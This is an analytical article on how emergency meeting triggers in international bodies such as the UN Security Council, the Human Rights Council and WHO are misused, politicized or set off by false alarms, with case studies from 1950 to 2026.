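# Misuse, false alarms and politicization of emergency meeting triggers in international agreements

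## What an emergency convening trigger is and how one can fail

An emergency convening trigger is a rule in an international agreement that requires or allows a body to meet outside its regular schedule after a request, a finding or an event. Agreements need such rules because most international bodies meet on a fixed schedule. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva, must hold at least three sessions a year under its own rules. The parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear explosions, are to hold one session a year, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. For its first three decades, the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, met from mid-September to mid-December and adjourned for the next nine months, according to United Nations University's *Uniting for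 Peace* (2024). If a war began in January, the Assembly could not meet to discuss it until September unless someone could call the members back.

Such rules also exist to get around deadlock. In 1950 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto its decisions, split over military action in Korea. The General Assembly responded with the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it take up a threat to the peace at once when disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Council from acting.

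Critics blamed politicisation and bias for the poor record of the Commission on Human Rights. Its successor, the Human Rights Council, was given two new mechanisms meant to do better, and one of them was special sessions for grave crises, according to Freedman (2011) in *New Mechanisms of the UN Human Rights Council*. Concern about misuse dates from the day the Council opened in 2006, when Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged its members to avoid "political point-scoring or petty manoeuvre" (Global Issues, *Old and new challenges for the Human Rights Council*, 2026).

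### From the event to the consequences

A trigger works in stages. Something happens, and someone learns of it. A state or an official then reports it or asks for a meeting. A gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether the report or request leads to a meeting, an inspection or a declaration. Any meeting that follows may or may not have consequences.

The International Health Regulations, the agreement under which the World Health Organization (WHO) raises the alarm about disease, spell out these stages in unusual detail. If a hospital finds a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, the national authorities must assess it with a decision instrument annexed to the Regulations. If it may amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is WHO's formal alarm, they must notify WHO within 24 hours, under the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the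 Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). Because the 24 hours start with the assessment rather than the first patient, a slow assessment breaks no deadline. If WHO learns of the outbreak from another source, it must ask the state to verify the report, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours, according to the fuller text in the Dutch treaty series, Officiële bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*.

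WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). If the Director-General thinks one is occurring, he or she consults the affected state. If they don't agree within 48 hours, the process continues under a procedure that involves an Emergency Committee of experts. The Director-General still makes the decision, and must consider the state's information, the decision instrument, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with traffic. The legal consequences are modest. WHO issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding and lapse after three months unless WHO extends them. But the declaration also allows WHO to make the state's information generally available to other governments, which, with some exceptions, it may not do beforehand.

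The Human Rights Council screens requests for special sessions much less. A request has to name the item for discussion and may include any other information the sponsors wish to provide. The only other requirement is support from one third of the membership, or 16 states. The Council should then meet two to five working days after the request. Iceland and four other states asked for a session on Iran in a letter that the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank, dates to 19 January 2026. Twenty-one members had signed by the time UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council to Hold Special Session* (2026) announced that the session would take place on 23 January.

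Even when nobody misuses a trigger and the meeting is convened quickly, its decisions may not be carried out. In February 2025, for example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked the Human Rights Council for a special session about the east of its own territory, and 27 members backed the request. The Council met and voted for a commission of inquiry. Swissinfo's *Twenty years after its creation, the Human Rights Council is under pressure* (2026) reported that a year later the commission had still not begun work because the UN was short of cash.

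### Who may call

The rules differ most in how many states or officials must agree before a meeting is called. At one end, the Security Council's president "shall call a meeting" when any member asks, under rule 2 in the United Nations' *Chapter I*. At the other end, more than half of all the parties must agree.

| Meeting or alarm | Who can set it off | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council meeting | Any one of its 15 members | None in the rule |
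| Human Rights Council special session | One member with the support of one third of the Council (16 of 47) | Two to five working days |
| CTBT special session | One party with the support of a majority of the parties | 30 days after the majority is reached |
| General Assembly emergency special session | Nine Security Council votes, with no veto, or a majority of UN members (97 of 193) | 24 hours |
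| PHEIC | WHO's Director-General | 48 hours to seek agreement with the affected state |

Some of these rules also provide other ways to trigger a meeting. The UN Secretary-General can bring a matter to the Security Council, and the CTBT's Executive Council can request a special session by itself. The 30-day limit in the table comes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' copy of the treaty (2026). The limit has never been tested because the CTBT is not in force, and all 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. The Security Council's rules, by contrast, date from 1946, and its members last amended them in 1982, according to the United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure*. Practice has since made rule 2 very strong, and the president turns down a formally requested meeting only if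 every member agrees, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that accompanies the standard handbook.

A request, in some cases backed by enough states, is sufficient to convene the Security Council, the Human Rights Council or the CTBT conference, without proof of an emergency. An emergency special session of the General Assembly requires an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, and a failure of the Security Council's permanent members to agree. But the states that judge whether these conditions are met also vote on the session, and they often don't call one. United Nations University lists NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia in 1999, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the war in Syria as cases where the conditions seemed to be met but no emergency session followed (on Syria, the Assembly acted by other routes).

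By August 2024 the Assembly had opened eleven emergency special sessions in 74 years, while the Human Rights Council had reached its thirty-ninth special session in under twenty years. The Council's lower bar probably explains part of the gap. The Council also deals with a different range of crises, and the Assembly reopens old sessions when it might have called new ones. Members have kept one on the Israeli-occupied territories available since 1997 and can resume it without a new veto.

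### Where a trigger fails

Each kind of failure has its usual place along the way from event to consequences.

The earliest failure is threshold shaping, in which those who run, measure or report on an activity arrange for it to stay below the level that would set off the trigger. At the request stage, the danger is a bad-faith request, made for a purpose other than dealing with the event it names. That purpose may be to obstruct other business or to grandstand, which means using the meeting mainly to address an outside audience. Drafters have long expected such requests. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a large enough majority can stop an inspection if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive" or clearly out of scope.

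Politicization means deciding whether an event is an emergency on grounds outside the agreed criteria, such as alliance or rivalry. It happens mostly at the screening stage. A false alarm is an alarm about an event that turns out not to be the emergency it was taken for. The mistake occurs when someone first interprets the signs, but people usually discover it only after the meeting. Alert fatigue is a weaker or slower response to alarms because there have been many of them. It can affect both the consequences of one alarm and the screening of the next. Credibility loss is closely related, and means that people believe a particular source less because its earlier alarms seemed wrong or exaggerated.

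Asking whether the caller was sincere and whether the event was real helps to distinguish these failures. A caller who requests a meeting over an unreal event raises a false alarm, and if the caller is insincere, the request is also made in bad faith. An insincere request about a real event is more awkward, because the request is an abuse but the meeting is still needed. If the caller is sincere and the event is real but the trigger still fails, the fault lies with someone else: a gatekeeper who politicizes the decision, an audience that has tired of alarms, or whoever concealed the event until late.

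The Security Council's meeting on Aleppo on 30 November 2016 shows how the two questions differ in practice. France and the United Kingdom had requested the meeting, and three UN officials briefed members on the worsening humanitarian crisis in the besieged city. That answers the second question about as well as any meeting is likely to. Russia's representative challenged the meeting on the first question. He said that the callers had long wanted regime change in Syria and that "the real reason is different": the fighters they supported were close to defeat. *France, United Kingdom call for meeting on Syria* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) cites the exchange to show that a request under rule 2 needs no formal letter. The exchange also shows that members can argue about motive without any means of settling it. France and the United Kingdom may well have wanted both to help Aleppo and to embarrass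 Russia.

In a hypothetical case, two states share a river under a treaty that lets any party convene its council within two days. Thousands of fish die below a chemical plant in the upstream state. The downstream state convenes the council, and delegates speak for three hours but leave without a decision.

In one version, the downstream ministry calls the council because it believes that the plant has leaked. A week later, the laboratory reports that an algal bloom had used up the oxygen in the water. The call was a false alarm, but it may still have been right given what the ministry knew. In another version, the fish die for the same reason, but the ministry gets the laboratory report before it calls the council. The request is then in bad faith, since the ministry knows about the algae and calls anyway because its neighbour is hosting an investors' summit that week and the press will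 be there.

Suppose instead that the plant did leak and the ministry has the samples to prove it. Politicization occurs if most of the council's members decline to find an emergency because they buy gas from the upstream state, even though the treaty's criteria plainly cover a leak of this size. In threshold shaping, the plant releases solvent for a month, each day slightly less than the amount its government must report, and the council meets four weeks late.

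The minutes could be identical in all four versions. Alert fatigue is the only failure that can't be seen in a single meeting, because it develops over repeated calls. In this case the leak is real, but it is the downstream state's fifth call in a year and the first four were false alarms caused by algae, so the other capitals have sent junior staff without instructions.

### Easy and hard triggers

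A rule of procedure can rely only on what is visible when a meeting is requested, namely the number of supporters, the date and the attached papers. The requester's motive is not visible, and the facts of the event often become clear only after the vote. Drafters therefore adjust how hard it is to call a meeting. The main tradeoff is that making meetings harder to call reduces bad-faith requests and false alarms but increases missed alarms, in which a real emergency sets off the trigger too late or not at all.

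The Human Rights Council's special session on Sri Lanka in May 2009, held about ten days after a thirty-year war ended, looks like a case of the second kind of lateness. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts Resolution on Assistance to Sri Lanka*, Sri Lanka's representative complained that supporters had canvassed for the session for several weeks because civilians were trapped in the fighting, that none were trapped any longer, and that a regular session was only days away. His government had an interest in saying so, and there was still much to discuss, since Amnesty International told the session that more than a quarter of a million displaced people were in de facto internment camps. But if he was right about the timing, the search for sixteen supporters took up the weeks when a meeting might have helped the people it was first meant for. The states that called the session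 also did not get the outcome they wanted. The Council voted 29 to 12 to commend the government's relief measures, with Switzerland, a co-sponsor of the session, voting against.

A strict definition can delay an alarm, just as a strict voting requirement can. The 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations added a level above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency", which requires, among other things, that the disease be overwhelming health systems or at high risk of doing so. In Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer*, the health-law scholar Lawrence Gostin objected that by the time of such a finding it is "almost too late to do anything about it". Because high risk is enough to meet this requirement, the Director-General can act earlier than Gostin fears, but only if willing to use that discretion. Gostin would prefer an alarm with several levels, each with its own consequences.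 This would ease the trade-off between late alarms and excessive ones but not remove it, since low levels that are easy to declare will also produce more alarms.

Requiring more supporters also favors states with many allies, whether or not their requests are sincere, so it can block a sincere state that has few. Drafters also cannot assume they will always be on the same side of the rule, since a state can be the subject of one meeting and request another. Two months after the January session on Iran, the Human Rights Council held an urgent debate, requested by Iran, China and Cuba, on an air attack on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab (UN Geneva, 2026). Unlike a higher threshold, better evidence can in principle reduce both false alarms and missed alarms, but only if the caller can get it.

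Anyone who drafts an emergency clause for an AI agreement will face the same choice about how much proof to require from callers, probably in a setting where a few companies and their home governments hold most of the evidence about an incident. Requiring proof would let those companies and governments control the trigger, but with no such requirement, rival states could summon one another over any rumour about a laboratory.

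## Calling a meeting to obstruct or to gain a platform

A state that calls an emergency meeting in bad faith usually wants to reach an audience, cause disruption or give an allegation official standing. The audience may be voters at home or readers of foreign newspapers. The meeting may take up the other members' afternoon or disrupt a rival's plans for the day. An allegation first made in a defence ministry's press release gains official standing when it becomes a UN agenda item, with a document number and a reply from a UN official.

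A single request can serve all of these aims and an honest one as well. Since the motive is hidden, other members can at best look for behaviour that would make little sense if the caller only wanted help with the event.

### Signs of each aim

A caller who wants an audience will insist on an open meeting where a closed one would do. This test works better if one also checks whether the caller has tried private channels. On 31 January 2022 the Security Council met in public, at the request of the United States, about Russian troops massing near Ukraine. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) recounts Russia's objection that the open format made the meeting "megaphone diplomacy aimed at the public". The US representative did not deny that she wanted an audience, but said that her government had already held more than 100 private meetings on the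 subject in recent weeks and that it was time to talk in public. Russia invaded 24 days later, so the open-meeting test alone would have flagged a caller who was right about the danger.

A caller who wants to disrupt will refuse another date. In May 2019 Russia asked the Council to discuss a new law on Ukrainian as the state language, which it said violated the Minsk agreements, the peace arrangements for eastern Ukraine. The letter arrived one working day before the requested date, 20 May, which was also the day of the new Ukrainian president's inauguration. Russia kept to that date even though six members proposed a later one and some said they had not had time to study the law (Sievers and Daws, 2019, *20 May 2019 meeting on Ukraine, requested by Russia*).

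A language law is no more dangerous on a Monday than on the following Thursday, so the refusal to move is fair evidence that the date mattered for some other reason. Russia did have an answer. The Council had added meetings on Syria and Burundi to that month's calendar when other members asked for them, and its representative said that refusing his would be "a gross example of double standards". (The Burundi meeting later slipped to June.)

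A caller who wants official standing for a claim will fight over the wording of the agenda, or take the claim from one forum to the next without adding much evidence. In November 2018, the day after Russian forces seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near Crimea, Russia asked the UN Security Council to meet under the heading "Violation of the borders of the Russian Federation". By long practice, an agenda heading should not prejudge what happened. Only four members voted for the agenda. The Council then immediately opened a new meeting on the same events under an older, more neutral heading about Ukraine. Members probably handled this request better than any other suspect request in the Council's recent history, because they rejected Russia's heading but still discussed the events.

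None of these signs proves a motive. Governments often have several, and the documents that would show which mattered most stay in the foreign ministry. The Council also has no agreed standard to judge a request by, because it has never set criteria for which meetings are valid and leaves the matter to each member's conscience, as Sievers and Daws explain in *Two procedural votes on the agenda during March 2024* (2024).

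Members can at least compare a state's arguments with its own past votes. In 2019, China supported the language-law meeting on the ground that the subject was already on the Council's agenda and a member had requested the meeting. But China had voted against meetings on North Korea in 2015, 2016 and 2017, although members had requested them and North Korea had been on the agenda since 2014. The principle China stated in 2019 therefore did not decide its votes, though the comparison doesn't show what did.

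### How members stop a Security Council meeting

In practice, the president's duty to call a meeting under rule 2 ends once the meeting is open. The president consults the members beforehand and chooses the time, so the wait can be long. In 2014, when Chad held the presidency, the Council held its first meeting on human rights in North Korea eleven working days after ten members had asked for it.

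Members must adopt the agenda before a meeting can do anything else. Normally the president reads it out, hears no comment and moves on, so quickly that observers can miss it. But any member may object. Members then argue for and against holding the meeting, and the president calls a vote on the agenda. Adoption needs nine of the fifteen votes, and the veto does not apply. Because only votes in favour count, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the agenda falls short, any members who want to comment do so, and the president adjourns the meeting.

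The agenda for the language-law meeting failed, with five votes for, six against and four abstentions. Russia's representative still took the floor three times before and after the vote, speaking for about 19 minutes in all. The Council's guidance recommends keeping statements to five minutes or less. The Council president, from Indonesia, reminded members to consider keeping to procedure. The British representative complained of "a substantive intervention on a meeting that is not happening". His Russian colleague asked what criteria he was using, a fair question because the Council has no rule on what a member may talk about before or after a procedural vote.

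The vote did prevent the briefers named in Russia's letter from speaking. That is a serious loss for a caller who wants the Council to hear evidence and act on it, but a minor one for a caller who wants an audience.

Voting against a speaker does not necessarily keep the speaker's remarks out of a Security Council meeting. In October 2020 Russia invited José Bustani, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to brief the Council on Syria. Only three members supported the invitation. Russia's representative then read Bustani's remarks into the record as part of his own statement, according to *Security Council Working Methods in Hard Times* (2023), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

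Russia asked the Security Council to meet on 25 March 2024 about the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia. France objected that marking milestones would do nothing for peace and said the Council should deal with Kosovo's present and future. Russia replied that the bombing still destabilised the Balkans and that Kosovo was still on the agenda. The proposed agenda failed, with three votes in favour and twelve abstentions. Three days later Russia tried again under a different heading, apparently because it thought the first heading had been the problem. This agenda also failed, with six votes in favour and none against. Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on* lists Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone as abstaining in the first vote and supporting the agenda in the second.

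After the first defeat, Russia's representative announced that he would demand an agenda vote at every Council meeting until members reached a better understanding. He got four such votes in three days, on subjects including Congo and North Korea, and the members adopted each agenda unanimously. On 1 April, Sievers and Daws wrote that Russia was keeping its word. But their later catalogue, which runs to August 2025, lists no protest vote after 28 March, so the campaign seems to have ended within the week. The votes took up little time, but they showed that a state that loses a procedural vote can use the same procedure against other members' agenda items.

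Screening requests only after a meeting has opened still gives the speaker a platform, but screening them earlier would take the platform away from sincere callers too. The Council in effect tried earlier screening during the pandemic, when it met by video. Members could not agree that these were formal meetings, so no one could force a procedural vote and every question of format needed consensus. After war broke out in the Ethiopian region of Tigray in November 2020, members discussed it only in closed sessions for months, although some wanted an open meeting. They held their first open briefing in July 2021. Security Council Report thinks the need for consensus may have contributed to the delay, but doubts whether a vote would have succeeded, because the Council's African members opposed a public meeting.

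### Russia's biological-weapons allegations of 2022

On 11 March 2022, in the third week of its invasion of Ukraine, Russia called an emergency meeting of the Council about what it said was a military biological programme there. Its representative said that Russian forces had discovered a hurried clean-up of the evidence. He said documents confirmed a network of at least 30 laboratories, which a US defence agency funded and supervised, and that scientists there were working to make plague, anthrax and cholera more dangerous. He also described research into spreading infections through migratory birds.

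Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, answered that the UN was not aware of any such programme. UN Press' *United Nations Not Aware of Any Biological Weapons Programmes* records the rest of the debate. The United States said that, with US help, Ukraine ran ordinary public health laboratories to detect diseases like COVID-19. Albania asked for proof instead of "fantasies and starry-eyed stories". Ukraine's delegate said that Russia was manipulating the Council at the expense of its credibility. China's representative, however, said that any concern about biological weapons should have the Council's attention and that Russia's concerns needed comprehensive clarification and verification.

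Nakamitsu also described two procedures that a worried state could use under the Biological Weapons Convention, and encouraged the parties to consider them. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Article V commits its members to consult one another about problems, if necessary in a formal meeting. Article VI lets a member that finds a breach complain to the Security Council, which may then investigate.

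After a second Council meeting in May, Russia requested a consultative meeting in Geneva, where it put its questions and the United States and Ukraine replied. The meeting ended without consensus. In October Russia lodged an Article VI complaint, saying that the two countries had not given the "necessary explanations". It was the first such complaint since the Convention came into force in 1975. At a third Council meeting, a UN disarmament official said that the UN still knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, and that the Convention gives no guidance on what an Article VI investigation should look like. The US ambassador called the meeting "a colossal waste of time", according to UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine*. Russia's draft resolution on the subject got too few votes to pass,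 so its opponents did not need a veto.

The best argument for Russia's good faith is that it followed the steps the UN official had pointed out, in the right order, as a state with an honest suspicion would have done. China's request for verification was also reasonable in itself, since "not aware of any" is weak assurance from an organisation that cannot send anyone to investigate.

However, Russia added little to the claim as it took it from forum to forum. In October its ambassador relied on a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry and a 2018 plan for technical assistance. The US had never hidden that it helped the laboratories, and the agreement's stated purpose was to stop the spread of pathogens and know-how that could be used in weapons. Russia was also at war with the country it accused, and had called the first meeting just over two weeks after invading.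 The allegation was very probably false, and a large part of Russia's aim was probably to give it official standing. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the officials who made the claim believed it.

Western members called the allegations lies and nonsense, but they did not try to stop any of the three meetings. The only two procedural votes of 2022 concerned other matters. Western members let Russia speak and answered it at the same meetings, the first of which lasted less than two hours. This takes less effort than fighting over the agenda, but it does nothing to prevent a fourth meeting.

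### Emergency sessions that stay open

In the General Assembly, the opportunity for abuse comes after the first meeting, because members can suspend an emergency special session and resume it later. The Assembly's seventh emergency session, on Palestine, opened in July 1980, nearly three months after the US veto that justified it. Members resumed it in April, June, August and September 1982. Yehuda Blum, a law professor who had been Israel's ambassador to the UN during those years, called this procedural abuse in 1986.

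Blum was hardly neutral, but the dates support part of his case. In April 1982 the Assembly's regular session had not yet closed either, and it met on the same day that the emergency session broke off. Delegates did not need an emergency procedure to meet. The eighth emergency session, on Namibia, looks even less urgent. The vetoes that led to it came in April 1981, but it opened on 3 September, twelve days before a regular session that already had Namibia on its agenda.

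The answer to Blum is that the situation persisted, since Israel still held the occupied territories in 1982. The June meeting also came about three weeks after Israel invaded Lebanon, which was an emergency in any ordinary sense. The UN's lawyers had advised in 1980 that the Secretary-General could not overrule a requesting government on whether there was a threat to the peace. That was for the Assembly to decide, and a majority had in effect done so by agreeing to meet. This reasoning is circular, but the rules give no one else that role.

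A lasting situation is worth continued discussion, but that doesn't make every later meeting urgent. Some emergency special sessions can still be resumed long after they first opened. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* lists two as running into 2026: the tenth, on the occupied Palestinian territory, which dates from 1997, and the eleventh, on Ukraine. The eleventh has the stronger claim to being an emergency session. It opened four days after Russia's invasion, and the Assembly adopted six resolutions in it by early March 2023, while the war continued and Russia could still veto Security Council action.

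Drafters could require each request to resume a session to name a new event. That rule would have allowed the June 1982 meeting on Lebanon and made the April meeting harder to justify. It would disadvantage people in slow emergencies, such as a long occupation or a siege, where harm builds up without any single event to cite.

### Would a stricter filter help?

Requiring more votes to hold a meeting could curb bad-faith requests, but objectors have also used the existing vote to oppose meetings that other members thought urgent.

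China objected to formal Security Council meetings on human rights in North Korea every year from 2014 to 2017. All four meetings went ahead, but those of 2015 and 2016, each requested by nine members, got exactly the nine votes they needed. The Council then held no such meeting until August 2023. In June 2024 China and Russia objected to another and lost the vote by a wide margin.

The objectors had more success in blocking a meeting on Syria. Seven members asked for a briefing on 19 March 2018 by the UN human rights chief, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein. France argued that the Council needed all the information it could get, including on human rights, and that one of Zeid's predecessors had briefed it on Syria in 2014. Russia said that human rights belonged to the Human Rights Council in Geneva and called the initiative "deeply politicized". China agreed that such discussions eroded the work of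 other UN bodies. Eight members voted for the agenda, four voted against, and the three African members abstained, so the meeting failed by one vote (Sievers and Daws, *Procedural vote blocks briefing in formal Council meeting on human rights*, 2018). Zeid briefed the members straight afterwards at a hastily arranged informal meeting, which lacked the standing of a formal one and was not subject to the Council's rules of procedure.

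Sievers and Daws describe 19 agenda votes between 2000 and August 2025. Without Russia's four protest votes, 15 remain in which members really disagreed about a proposed meeting:

| Votes in favour | Proposed meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | NATO's 1999 bombing (25 March 2024) | Stopped |
| 4 | "Violation of the borders of the Russian Federation" (2018) | Stopped |
| 5 | Ukrainian language law (2019) | Stopped |
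| 6 | NATO's 1999 bombing (28 March 2024) | Stopped |
| 8 | Human rights in Syria (2018) | Stopped |
| 9 | Zimbabwe (2005); North Korea (2015 and 2016); Myanmar (2018); Venezuela (2019) | Held |
| 10 | Myanmar (2006); North Korea (2017); Russian troops near Ukraine (2022) | Held |
| 11 | North Korea (2014) | Held |
| 12 | North Korea (2024) | Held |

Russia requested all four of the meetings that got six votes or fewer, and the nine-vote rule blocked them all. Raising the threshold to ten would have blocked no more of Russia's requests, because none had succeeded, but it would have blocked five other meetings, two of them on North Korea. A threshold of eleven would also have blocked the meeting on Russian troops, held less than four weeks before the invasion. A threshold of eight would have allowed the Syria briefing and still blocked all four of Russia's requests.

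Nothing in the table favours a higher threshold, but fifteen votes are a small sample, and members might vote differently under a different rule. A state that abstains because it knows the agenda will pass might reconsider if its vote would decide the matter. The table would also look the same if Russia had been sincere about the language law but unpopular.

### The Iran meetings of 2026

The same procedure was used heavily in 2026 over Iran. A 2015 nuclear deal had suspended UN sanctions on the country and included a "snapback" mechanism to restore them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback in August 2025. They and their allies hold that it restored both the sanctions and the committee that oversees them. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), China and Russia reply that the snapback was invalid, that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025,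 and that the "Non-Proliferation" item left the Council's agenda the same day.

In March 2026 the United States, as Security Council president, scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. China and Russia blocked the Council's monthly programme, a planning tool with no legal force, and the US convened the meeting anyway. On 12 March Russia asked for a vote on the agenda and lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Security Council Report, *April 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

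Colombia followed the American precedent in June, and Russia again objected as soon as the president read out the agenda, according to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). On 10 September, under France's presidency, the agenda vote was again 11 to 2 with the same two abstentions, the Iranian agency ABNA24 reported in *Russia and China Reject Efforts to Revive UN Sanctions Mechanism Against Iran*. A week later Russia disputed the agenda, then joined China in vetoing a US draft resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). In late October the Council met again on Iran's nuclear programme, over Russian and Chinese objections, after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer the matter to it,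 according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026).

Some signs of bad faith also point to the states that called the meeting. Before the June meeting, Security Council Report expected no briefer, and there was no committee report to discuss because China and Russia had objected to the draft. Members were likely to repeat what they had said before. Holding a briefing on the committee's work under the disputed heading helps establish that the committee exists, which looks much like seeking official standing for a claim. The callers would say that the committee does exist and that the resolution that created it requires a report every 90 days. Both sides may be sincere, since they disagree about a point of law that an agenda vote cannot decide.

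China and Russia have lost these agenda votes, but they have had more success where decisions need consensus, as in the sanctions committee. By mid-September, Council members had still not agreed on who would chair the Council's committees that year, so the Iran committee had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Diplomats told the paper that the two countries had also rejected all eight experts the UN proposed in April to monitor the sanctions.

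## Politicization: when alliances decide which events count as emergencies

Voting with allies becomes politicization only when alliances decide what counts as an emergency. It is not an abuse in itself, since states do it in every international body, where they also bargain over budgets, wording and committee chairs.

A consistency test can help to tell the two apart. The test compares how a body treated two events that come out the same on all of its published criteria. If the body declared only one of them an emergency, something outside the criteria made the difference. That could be an alliance, but it could also be a mistake or a change in who was making the decision.

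The test is weakened by the fact that no two events are fully alike. In the hypothetical river treaty, a council that wants to excuse one leak and condemn another can always point to some difference, such as the species of fish each leak killed. It helps to ask whether the difference matters under the criteria, and whether anyone mentioned it before the council had to defend its decision. Even so, a single pair of events rarely proves much.

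The test also needs criteria, and the Human Rights Council has almost none for its special sessions. Critics can therefore easily accuse the Council of politicization but struggle to prove the charge. WHO has three written criteria for a PHEIC, so outsiders can at least check its decisions against them.

### The 2009 session on Sri Lanka

Seventeen members, one more than required, called the Council's special session on Sri Lanka in May 2009. Human Rights Watch (2009) lists them as ten European states, Canada, Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay, Mauritius and South Korea. The UN estimated that more than 7,000 civilians had been killed since late January. At the session, the UN human rights chief, Navi Pillay, called for an independent international investigation.

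In their draft resolution, the seventeen states deplored abuses by both the army and the Tamil Tigers, the separatist force the army had just defeated. They urged the government to cooperate fully with aid organisations and investigate attacks on journalists, and asked Pillay to keep the Council informed.

Sri Lanka was not a member of the Council, but it put forward its own draft. Its ambassador said the text had grown from 17 paragraphs to 29 to include other delegations' concerns. The draft commended the government's relief work, welcomed a proposal to resettle most of the displaced within six months, and acknowledged a commitment to give aid agencies access "as may be appropriate". It also urged other countries to send more money. Human Rights Watch objected that the draft dealt only with the Tigers' abuses and reaffirmed the principle of non-interference in a state's domestic affairs.

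Germany, speaking for the Council's EU members and several other states, proposed nine amendments to Sri Lanka's draft resolution. EU members wanted the text to call for investigations and for reports back to the Council. Cuba said the amendments would rewrite the resolution and moved to cut off debate on them. The motion passed by 22 votes to 17, with 7 abstentions, so the Council never voted on the amendments. It then adopted Sri Lanka's draft by 29 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions.

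According to the roll calls published by UN Geneva, all 12 votes against the resolution came from the 17 states that had called the session. Four more of those states abstained, and Uruguay voted in favour because it thought the text had improved enough. Of the 26 African and Asian states on the 47-member Council, 22 backed the resolution.

One third of the members can therefore open a session, but the side with more votes decides the outcome. A group of sixteen that persuades nobody else will lose, and may end up worse off than if it had not asked, because the government it wanted to examine can now quote a resolution in its own favour. Some members that expect to lose may therefore keep quiet about a real emergency. The seventeen did get a public debate, including Pillay's call for an investigation, and the Council's president, a Nigerian diplomat, refused to treat the lack of consensus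 as a failure.

It is harder to say whether the outcome was politicized. Switzerland's delegate applied a version of the consistency test when he complained that the text, unlike the outcome of every other special session, provided for no follow-up. A closer comparison is the session on Gaza four months earlier, when the Council had the same 47 members. They voted 33 to 1 to send a fact-finding mission, with Canada opposed and 13 members, most of them European, abstaining. Most of the states that voted for the Gaza mission later voted to commend Sri Lanka, and most of those that opposed the Sri Lanka text had not supported the mission. Chile and Mexico voted as consistent supporters of inquiries would, backing the Gaza mission and opposing the Sri Lanka text.

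Both camps can give reasons for treating the two cases differently. The Gaza mission's mandate covered only violations by Israel, which gave European members a reason to abstain. Sri Lanka's supporters could say that a government that has just won a civil war on its own soil is not an occupying power. South Africa's delegate also pointed to a joint statement by Sri Lanka and the UN Secretary-General that already dealt with accountability. These differences are real, but they are less persuasive because the votes followed regional alliances so closely.

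A state can make its conduct easier to test by adopting a rule in advance. Brazil's delegate said that her government systematically abstains on UN motions to cut off debate, and Argentina's delegate said that his government customarily votes against them. Both governments followed these practices when the motion concerned Sri Lanka.

### Which countries get a session

By the end of January 2026 the Council had held 39 special sessions. The table groups them by the country or territory each was about.

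| Subject | Sessions | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's conduct in the Palestinian territories (8) and Lebanon (1) | 9 | 2006 (three), 2008, 2009 (two), 2014, 2018, 2021 |
| Syria | 5 | 2011 (three), 2012, 2016 |
| Sudan | 4 | 2006, 2021, 2023, 2025 |
| Myanmar | 3 | 2007, 2017, 2021 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 2 | 2008, 2025 |
| Iran | 2 | 2022, 2026 |
| Sri Lanka, Haiti, Côte d'Ivoire, Libya, Central African Republic, Iraq, Burundi, South Sudan, Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Ukraine | 1 each | 2009 to 2022 |
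| No single country (food prices, the financial crisis, Boko Haram) | 3 | 2008, 2009, 2015 |

The best-known charge of selectivity is that the Council singles out Israel. The evidence for this is strongest in the Council's early years. Six of its first twelve special sessions concerned Israel's conduct, compared with three of the twenty-seven since. The Council has held no special session on the Gaza war that began in October 2023, although it has discussed the war at regular sessions.

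Other governments complain that Western states use the sessions against poorer countries. In 2009 Sri Lanka's ambassador said that the states now alleging "war crimes" were the ones that had claimed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That accusation is fairer to the United Kingdom than to France or Germany, which had opposed the invasion of Iraq. Still, no special session has been about China, the United States or Saudi Arabia, and the only one directed at Russia was the session on Ukraine.

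Defenders of the sessions can reply that a crisis in one country is no less serious because the Council ignored another. The Council's president made a similar point in 2009, saying that members diminish the Council's purpose when they begin to select what it should discuss. This is a good argument against blocking a session, but a weaker defence of the members who call one, since they also select what the Council discusses.

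Counting special sessions can also mislead, because there is no agreed number of sessions for a given crisis. A long occupation or civil war will naturally lead to several. The Council can also act outside special sessions. It held an urgent debate on the Minab school attack, and it set up an inquiry into the war in Yemen at a regular session without ever holding a special session on it.

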